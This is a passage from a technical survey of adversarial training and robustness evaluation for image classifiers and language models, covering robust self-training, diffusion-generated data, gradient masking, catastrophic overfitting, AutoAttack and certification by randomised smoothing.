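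Recent tests have been less favourable than the AlpacaEval scores. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise inside the layers of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On two broad tests of language understanding, only some noise settings scored higher than fine-tuning without noise. The experiments varied the strength of the noise and the number and choice of layers that received it, so a few settings would probably have scored higher by chance.

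*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives a closer test of worst-case perturbations, using a system that judges whether an argument is logically valid regardless of its content. A version with FreeLB and a version with a consistency penalty that takes less compute both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because of the training time. This is one task, and the two versions differed in more than FreeLB, but AdvProp's value on images also depended largely on how much compute it needed.

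*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations are useful in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. They worked best on the embeddings, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0001, and accuracy fell sharply when deeper layers were perturbed. This is the reverse of what Szegedy and his co-authors had found on images.

### Why lower test error is not protection

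Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a regulariser. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, and someone who submits text to a classifier cannot alter the embeddings directly.

Their settings also allow a rough estimate of how far the perturbations are from real edits. On IMDB each embedding had 256 entries, each normalised to a variance of one, so two words drawn at random from the text are typically √(2 × 256) ≈ 23 apart. A budget of 5 for the entire review worked well. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbours of "great" had cosine distances of at least 0.16, which for vectors of typical length (16) means a Euclidean distance of at least 9. Replacing one word even with a near-synonym would therefore usually exceed the budget, so the network practically never trained on a point that represents a different review.

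Zhu and colleagues called their embedding attacker strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that text does not allow. This holds only if the allowed perturbation is large enough to reach the embeddings of the edited text. They also measured robustness on perturbed embeddings, as the largest increase in loss near an example, rather than on altered sentences. *Small Data, Big Noise* interprets embedding noise as realistic edits such as swapped words or deleted characters, but a change of 0.0001 per entry is very unlikely to turn one token into another.

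Some evidence does involve real text. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a set of implication problems that people wrote to mislead earlier models, and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. It fell by 1.4 points on the first of the set's three rounds and rose by 5.9 on the third. Nobody wrote these problems against SMART itself, so they measure accuracy on hard text, not resistance to an attacker who adapts. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that adversarial perturbations during pretraining improved both the accuracy and the robustness of BERT and RoBERTa.

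There is also a theoretical argument for a connection. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies embedding perturbations as a defence for language models, using a simplified attention model. It proves an upper bound on the error under altered inputs, and this bound falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations, though the error itself may not. The bound also depends on the embedding matrix, which should stretch inputs neither too much nor too little in any direction, so the paper adds a penalty that keeps the stretching similar across directions.

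## Unlabelled and generated data as a source of robustness

Virtual adversarial training uses unlabelled images to lower the clean error. In 2019, four research groups independently reported that unlabelled images can also raise robust accuracy, and this use has had a more lasting effect. The leading method for training robust image classifiers now uses millions of images generated by another network.

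### Why robust learning needs more examples

The work began with a negative result. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and d inputs. Each example is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a vector of length √d that the learner has to estimate. The noise on each input has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), so when d is large a single input barely indicates the class. The number of labelled examples a learner needs depends on the goal:

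- For ordinary learning, one labelled example x with label y is enough. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights yx has an error of at most 1%, provided σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4).
- For robust learning under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every learning method fails if it has at most cε²√d / log d labelled examples, where c is a constant. Its expected error under attack is then at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is about as bad as guessing.

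The formula for linear classifiers explains the difference. An attacker can lower the score of a classifier with weights w by ε‖w‖₁, which includes every error in w. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and w is the average of yx over the labelled examples. The score then favours the correct class by 10,000 on average, however many examples there are. With one example, the clean error is below 0.01%. The table shows the results when the attacker can change each input by up to 0.5.

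| Labelled examples | Drop in score under attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 10,800 | 71% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 5,800 | under 0.01% |

The errors in w are random and mostly cancel on a clean example, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Averaging over n examples reduces the errors to about σ/√n, and they no longer decide the outcome once they are at most about 1/ε. This takes roughly ε²σ² examples, a number that grows as ε²√d. For a fixed ε, 100 times as many input dimensions means a robust classifier needs about ten times as many labels, while an ordinary classifier still needs only one label.

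Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this problem, unlike in the one that Tsipras and his co-authors constructed. A classifier built from the true θ is both accurate and robust for any ε up to one half. The only obstacle is a shortage of examples, and Schmidt's result left open whether the additional examples need labels.

### The part that needs no labels

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, bounded the error under attack by two parts, much like those of TRADES, only one of which needs labels. For a classifier f from a family F, trained on n labelled examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − q:

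$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\big]}_{\text{stability}}\;+\;\underbrace{\hat R(f)+\mathrm{Rad}(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/q)}{2n}}}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The left side is the error under attack on new data. The stability part is the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change, which does not involve labels. The accuracy part is a standard bound on the clean error, consisting of the error R̂ on the labelled examples, a measure Rad of how well the family F can fit random labels, and a term that shrinks as n grows.

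If a classifier has a clean error of 10% and an attacker can change its prediction on 30% of inputs, its error under attack is between 30% and 40%, depending on how many of those inputs it already misclassified. The boundary error in TRADES counts only images that the network classifies correctly, so measuring it requires labels. Zhai et al. dropped that condition. The sum of clean error and boundary error then becomes an upper bound on the error under attack, instead of being equal to it, and unlabelled data can help reduce that bound.

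The bound gives only a weak numerical guarantee for deep networks. Dong's team found that such networks can fit random labels on CIFAR-10, which makes Rad so large that the bound allows almost any error. The bound is still useful because it shows that labels are needed only for ordinary accuracy, which takes far fewer examples than robustness in Schmidt's problem.

In that problem, Zhai and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d are enough to keep the error under attack to at most 1%, for any ε up to one half. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled points spread out most. This is close to the direction of θ, because the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin. The single label then determines which side belongs to which class.

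### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used pseudo-labels instead. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use this network to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. A weight sets how much the unlabelled images count.

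The first network does not have to be robust, because it only processes clean images. Carmon and his co-authors pointed out that the usual semi-supervised setting is different, because labels there are so scarce that the first classifier is poor. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network is already about 96% accurate, so most pseudo-labels are right, which leaves the second network to learn stability.

They took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Most images in the collection belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh for everything else. They left out images that were close to a test image and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, which added 500,000 images to the 50,000 labelled ones. They used the robust loss from TRADES, with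 an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column of the table gives accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, including one they tuned against their own network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

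The extra images raised accuracy under attack by 7.1 points. They gave no protection when the second network also trained in the ordinary way. A fifth of the images provided about half the gain, so the benefit per image falls as the set grows.

Carmon and colleagues also measured a gain that does not depend on the choice of attack. They trained networks to give stable predictions under random noise, then classified each image by the most common prediction across many noisy copies. This method provides a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction. Adding the unlabelled images raised the share of test images with a correct and certified prediction from 58.6% to 63.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.

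They used SVHN to measure the effect of missing labels. It has about 73,000 core training images and another 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. They trained once without the extra images, once with the extra images but not their labels, and once with both. The attack budget was 4.

| Training on SVHN | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core images and pseudo-labelled extra images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
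| Core images and extra images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The pseudo-labels added 10.7 points, compared with the 11.1 that the true labels would have added. This is a favourable case for pseudo-labelling, because the extra images are easy and so the first network probably labelled nearly all of them correctly.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). They too studied Schmidt's problem and added Tiny Images to CIFAR-10, and Carmon's team described the two sets of results as comparable. The methods differ mainly in their losses. Carmon's team used the TRADES loss, while Uesato's team applied the pseudo-labels to the attacked images, as in PGD training. The best version of Uesato's method also added a stability penalty. The similar gains from different losses suggest that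 the data mattered more than the details of the method.

### Attack strength and the number of images

Zhai and his co-authors tested their idea on CIFAR-10 alone, keeping 5,000 or 10,000 labels and using the remaining training images unlabelled. At each training step, they took the network's current prediction for an unlabelled image as its label and used PGD to search for the perturbation that most increased the loss on that label. The next table gives their results with 10,000 labels, under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8.

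| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 10,000 labelled images | 73.8% | 37.5% |
| With 40,000 unlabelled images, seven attack steps | 73.4% | 42.5% |
| With 40,000 unlabelled images, one attack step | 78.6% | 2.3% |
| PGD training, 50,000 labelled images | 85.4% | 50.0% |

The unlabelled images provided two fifths of the gain that they would have provided with labels. With 10,000 labels, the one-step version had the best clean accuracy of the three but almost no robustness. Zhai and his co-authors described this version as almost the same as virtual adversarial training. Its single step may have been shorter than the budget, since the seven-step attack moved each pixel by only 2 at a time. Even so, the result confirms that a method can use unlabelled images to lower the clean error without making the network robust.

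Carmon's team also adapted virtual adversarial training to their setting, with stronger attacks and the same extra images. It was only slightly better than training on labelled images alone, and robust self-training was 3 to 6 points more accurate. This is plausibly because virtual adversarial training takes its targets from the network while it is still learning, whereas robust self-training takes them from a more accurate network that has already been trained.

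A large number of unlabelled images can make up for missing labels. When Carmon and his co-authors removed all but 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels but kept their 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, the network was more robust than one trained only on all 50,000 labelled images. By contrast, stronger augmentation of the labelled images added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

### Why clean accuracy also improves

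On CIFAR-10, TRADES had a clean accuracy about 11 points lower than an ordinary network. With the unlabelled images, robust self-training was 6.7 points below ordinary self-training on the same data, so the extra images reduced the gap by roughly two fifths.

The staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues may explain why unlabelled data helps adversarial training. In this problem, adversarial training makes errors on steps that contain no training example. Ordinary training is nearly right at every whole number, so it can supply good pseudo-labels for those steps, giving adversarial training an example on each one. In their simulations, 1,000 unlabelled points brought the robust predictor's clean error close to that of ordinary training.

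This remedy works only if the loss of clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data. It cannot recover accuracy that depends on fragile features, as in the problem Tsipras and his co-authors studied. The remaining 6.7-point loss on CIFAR-10 could come from either cause, because additional images were still producing gains at 500,000.

### Wrong pseudo-labels and irrelevant images

Wrong pseudo-labels slow learning in Schmidt's problem but do not stop it. If a third of them are wrong, the correct and incorrect ones partly cancel, and the average of the pseudo-labelled examples points in the direction of θ but is only a third as long. The noise does not shrink with it, so the learner needs about nine times as many examples to reach the same precision. Carmon and his co-authors proved that the number of unlabelled examples needed still grows only as ε²√d, which is the same rate as for labelled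 examples and slower than Zhai's method requires. However, the constant in their proof is 72 times the one for labelled data.

Irrelevant images do more harm. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples are relevant and the rest are pure noise, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When half are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. Carmon's team tested this on CIFAR-10 by mixing random Tiny Images into the unlabelled set. Robustness still improved noticeably when only half the images were relevant. The irrelevant images hurt the networks trained with random noise, which provide the certificates, more than the adversarially trained ones.

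In practice, errors in pseudo-labels are not random, because a poor classifier makes the same mistakes again and again. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime*, therefore replaced the first network, or teacher, with one trained by FixMatch, which learns from the unlabelled images too. They made two further changes:

- The new network learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of a single pseudo-label, so that an uncertain teacher does not produce a confident target.
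- The TRADES penalty counts more for an unlabelled image when the network agrees with the teacher on the clean version, or when an attack moves its prediction away from the teacher's.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. Every row uses the same network design. In rows that use only some of the labels, the remaining training images serve as unlabelled data.

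| Method | Labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50,000 | 83.9% | 51.7% |
| Robust self-training, ordinary teacher | 4,000 | 79.8% | 46.7% |
| Robust self-training, FixMatch teacher | 4,000 | 83.4% | 49.3% |
| Yang's method | 4,000 | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Yang's method | 500 | 82.9% | 50.8% |
| Yang's weighted penalty | 50,000 | 87.0% | 52.0% |

The better teacher alone raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.6. With 8% of the labels, the full method was as robust as TRADES with all of them. The last row, where the new penalty is applied to fully labelled data, is a fairer comparison. Relative to that row, removing 92% of the labels lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points and robust accuracy by only 0.3.

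The method depends on a teacher that can learn from few labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 4,000 labels gave a clean accuracy of 54.3% and a robust accuracy of 25.6%. With 2,000 labels, these fell to 33.7% and 16.8%.

### An attacker who moves the whole distribution

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, combined unlabelled data with a different kind of attacker. In ordinary adversarial training, every image has the same budget. In distributionally robust training, the budget limits only the average cost of all the changes, so the attacker may move some images a long way and leave others alone. The usual way to solve this problem is to charge the attacker a price γ for distance:

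$$\phi(x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big]$$

For each unlabelled image, Najafi and colleagues computed φ for every possible class and gave each class a weight proportional to exp(−φ). If the values for three classes are 0.2, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The network trains mostly on the label that is easiest to defend, but the other labels still contribute. With ten classes, this takes ten attacks per unlabelled image, so they also tested a faster version that considers only the most likely classes.

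Their experiments used 1,000 labels on MNIST and SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the lowest clean test error each method reached across its settings.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust, labelled images only | 4.67% | 10.89% | 21.62% |
| Distributionally robust with unlabelled images, fast version | 1.29% | 6.19% | 17.94% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 1.30% | 5.47% | 15.19% |

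The unlabelled images lowered the error substantially on all three datasets, but virtual adversarial training did better on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and about equally well on MNIST. Under attack, the new method was more robust than its labels-only counterpart on all three. It also beat virtual adversarial training on SVHN, while on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the more robust method depended on the type of attack. The new method's main advantage is theoretical, because Najafi and his co-authors proved a bound on the worst-case error for new data that holds if the share of labelled examples is large enough for the task.

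### Generated images

A suitable collection of unlabelled images does not exist for every task. A diffusion model can supply one. This is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, a recipe from 2023 that relies on such images is arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

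1. Train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images, without any outside data.
2. Generate between 1 million and 50 million new images. The model creates each one for a chosen class, which then serves as its label.
3. Train the classifier on real and generated images with the TRADES loss, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 8.

Generated images help even though the diffusion model was trained on only the 50,000 images already available to the classifier. This is probably because a classifier trained for many passes over the same images memorises how to resist attacks on those particular images. With 50 million generated images, it seldom trains on the same one twice. Generated images also remove the need to search for relevant photographs and pseudo-label them, although an image that does not clearly show its intended class has the same effect as a wrong pseudo-label.

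Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal features, which were varied and somewhat robust. A linear classifier trained on these features resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed robust training to withstand larger ones. They added a term to the main classifier's loss that rewards similarity between its features for an attacked image and the diffusion model's features. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they started from networks pretrained on other data and generated 4 million images.

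For each image, the recipe needs ten gradient computations for the attack and about two more to train on the clean and altered versions, so a training step takes roughly 12 times as much computation as an ordinary one. One pass through 50 million generated images then takes about as much computation as 12,000 ordinary passes through CIFAR-10, not counting the computation needed to generate the images.

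### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack. The ranking excludes defences that rely on randomness or extra optimisation when they classify an image, because stronger attacks have often broken them. The next table compares the most robust entries on *VanillaBench* in July 2026 with the average of all entries and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network.

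| | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNet, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust entry, under AutoAttack | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Most robust entry, clean | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Average entry, under AutoAttack | 53.4% | 46.7% |
| Average entry, clean | 87.5% | 73.1% |
| Best ordinary network, clean | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 entry is a very large Wide ResNet with 94 layers. The 2023 diffusion recipe appears in the ranking as Wang2023Better, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives its robust accuracy as 70.7%. Carmon's network had 62.5% in 2019 under a weaker set of attacks. Network size and training methods changed along with the data, so these figures do not show how much the generated images contributed. The ranking records each entry's architecture and whether it used extra data, but not its training computation, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from more computation.

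The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 or earlier, so newer networks may be somewhat better. The best one listed misclassifies 24.7% of test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, compared with 6.4% without an attack.

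## Why the attack used in training misses examples inside its own set

An adversarially trained network can fail on changes outside its threat model, such as a rotation of the image. It can also fail on perturbations well within the training budget, because the training attack tries only a tiny fraction of the perturbations the budget allows.

### The size of the set

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each value can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 possibilities. Ignoring the limits at black and white, the image has 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted variants, and a ten-step attack tries ten of them.

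When the classifier is linear, FGSM finds the worst variant of an image in a single step, even though the set is just as large, because each pixel value affects the score independently of the others. In a deep network, the effect of changing one value depends on the rest, and no simple formula gives the worst combination.

Gradient steps would still lead to the worst point if the loss were a concave function of the input, like a single hill, because every uphill path would end at the same height. The loss of a deep network has many hills of different heights, and PGD may stop on a low one. The perturbation δ̂ that it finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst loss:

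$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Training reduces the left side, and the right side need not follow.

For very small networks, researchers can measure how much the search misses. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. They then tested the networks at a budget of 0.1, both with PGD and with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists.

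| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| FGSM from a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |

PGD took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points, yet it missed a harmful perturbation for up to 1% of the digits. This gap is small, but larger than the difference between the two networks. The exact calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time either at the full training budget of 0.3 or on datasets larger than MNIST.

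### How a network weakens its own attack

The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM still misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, so training had not made it fully resistant even to the attack it was trained on. Its error was slightly higher, 19.6%, when the FGSM examples were computed using the gradient of the original network, trained without adversarial examples, instead of its own.

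*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for such results. A network's weights determine both how it classifies an altered image and which altered image the attack produces. One-step training can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making its gradient point in a harmless direction, which is called gradient masking.

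For example, suppose changing one input value by −8 raises the loss from 0.1 to 3.0, while changing it by +8 raises the loss only to 0.2. If a small bump in the loss makes the loss increase towards +8 at the clean image, FGSM changes the value by +8, reaches a loss of 0.2, and misses the loss of 3.0 at −8.

Tramèr and his co-authors found gradient masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had trained on ImageNet with one-step attacks. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3, letting attacks change each pixel by up to about 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives error rates on the altered images.

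| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Taking a random step with half the budget and then a gradient step with the other half more than doubled the adversarially trained network's error. It also raised the error more than two gradient steps did, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the clean image. The gradient had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so the loss had not become flat around the images. The gradient was steeper but pointed in the wrong direction for finding adversarial examples.

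Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack itself less effective, as well as teaching the network to resist it. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

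To remedy this, they took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, whose gradients the new network cannot influence. They tested a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, on attacks computed on networks not used in its training. The highest error under any of these attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The method did not protect against multi-step attacks by someone who knows the network's weights.

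Adding a random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate under the randomised one-step attack, but only 18.0% accurate under PGD with 20 steps.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Wong's team showed that one-step training can work if the random start is drawn from the whole permitted range. Tramèr's random step, by contrast, always moved each value by the same amount. The next table shows the Wong team's results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. PGD again took 50 steps from ten starting points.

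| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

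Clean accuracy does not reveal the two failures. They also happen suddenly, within a couple of epochs, to networks that had been reasonably robust. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply at around epoch 13, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images. Wong and his co-authors named this catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack, whereas in the robust overfitting that Rice's team studied, it fits its training images too closely.

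The failures may occur because the training perturbations vary too little. One step of 8 from the clean image moves almost every value to −8 or +8, and so does a step of 16 from any permitted starting point, after projection back into the budget. In both cases the network trains only on variants made entirely of these extremes, about 10⁹²⁵ of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ in total. Steps of 8 or 10 from a random start also produce values in between. Wong and colleagues found that the harmful perturbations PGD produced for a collapsed network contained more of these intermediate values than those for a robust network, as expected if too little variety is the cause.

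Later researchers have tried learned starting points, attacks without the projection step, and penalties that keep gradients similar between clean and altered images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these remedies and concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026), which covers a newer fast method, still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline because that training is known to collapse.

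The collapse is easy to detect. Wong's team ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell. For the network whose training attack started from the clean image, stopping early preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9%, though clean accuracy was only 71.1%. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another warning sign. FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in one-step training, but a large gap opens once gradient masking begins. The gap stays small during PGD training.

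The successful runs are evidence that training doesn't have to find the worst perturbation. Training with one gradient step per image gave a robust accuracy within five percentage points of training with seven-step PGD, so a network can generalise from a few perturbed versions of an image to many others. Wong and his co-authors concluded that a rough search may be enough for training, although testing requires a strong one.

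### AutoAttack and the problem of testing

Testing with a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identified two reasons PGD can fail as a test. Its fixed step size may not suit the network, and it usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can vanish.

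The gradient can vanish when a network's scores are far apart. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 9, 5 and 1 before converting them to probabilities. The first class, which is correct, gets a probability of 0.98. Multiplying all the scores by 100 never changes a prediction, but the probabilities of the other classes fall below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

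Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores and the correct class has the highest, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

In the example it is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. It rises to zero as the second class's score approaches the first's.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

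- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at a particular wrong class. It runs once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

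The combination matters because each attack can fail badly on some network. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. One network is from Mądry's group, and the other two were published as defences by Pang's and Xiao's groups in 2020.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
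| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

If judged only by the cross-entropy attack, Pang's network would appear about twice as robust as Mądry's, but it has no robustness. FAB fooled Xiao's network on no additional images, while the random search was the most effective attack.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from published work. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. Most of the well-known adversarially trained networks lost only about three points. Mądry's fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%, and Carmon's from 62.5% to 59.5%.

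Wong's team measured 46.1% accuracy for their network trained with a one-step attack, using 50-step PGD from ten starting points, but other attacks lowered it to 43.2%. Repeating the same attack is therefore weak evidence that it has found the worst perturbations. On the team's ImageNet networks trained with FGSM, using ten starting points instead of one lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

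Many other published defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) notes that early defences often hid the gradient from the attacker, and that adapted attacks got around this. AutoAttack cannot adapt to a new defence in this way because its settings are fixed, so Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test rather than a final one.

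The choice of source network can also make a test misleading. Awad and colleagues applied perturbations computed on one ImageNet network to others. Adversarially trained networks classified 48.1% of the images correctly when the perturbations came from ordinary networks, but only 13.2% when they came from other adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training seems to give different networks similar weaknesses. The perturbation budget was 16, four times RobustBench's ImageNet budget, so the results may differ for perturbations within the usual budget.

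### Attack ensembles in 2026

AutoAttack's results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can lower them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) searches automatically for a combination of attacks instead of using AutoAttack's hand-picked one. It reports that RobustBench lists the best known estimate for each network alongside the AutoAttack figure.

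AutoAttack checks whether a perturbation within one chosen budget can fool the network. The attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead search for the smallest perturbation that fools it on each image, which gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12, the estimate is 75% at a budget of 4 and 50% at a budget of 8.

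They collected seven attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. This gives a curve of the lowest accuracy the collection can produce at each perturbation budget, which they call the attack frontier. Running the whole collection takes a lot of computation, so they built smaller ensembles step by step, each time adding the attack or extra steps that brought the curve closest to the frontier per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A user can choose an ensemble with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image and extend a smaller run later.

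Scionis and his co-authors built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks under ℓ1 budgets, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The comparison is approximate because they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from separate runs at ten budgets.

The improvement is small for the ℓ∞ budgets that most benchmarks use. On a scale where 100% means reaching the frontier at every budget, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 networks, and the new ensembles scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7% and the ensembles' was 98.4%. The ensembles also cover perturbations that change only a few input values but by any amount, and AutoAttack has no version for these.

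The curves show that a network's rank can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. With ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places.

However, the frontier depends on the seven attacks in the collection. If all seven miss a harmful perturbation, an ensemble can score 100% and still miss it.

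### Certificates and randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the search altogether, because it is a proof about the whole set. Carmon's team obtained theirs by randomised smoothing, a majority vote over many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise, which also works for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing this majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

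$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

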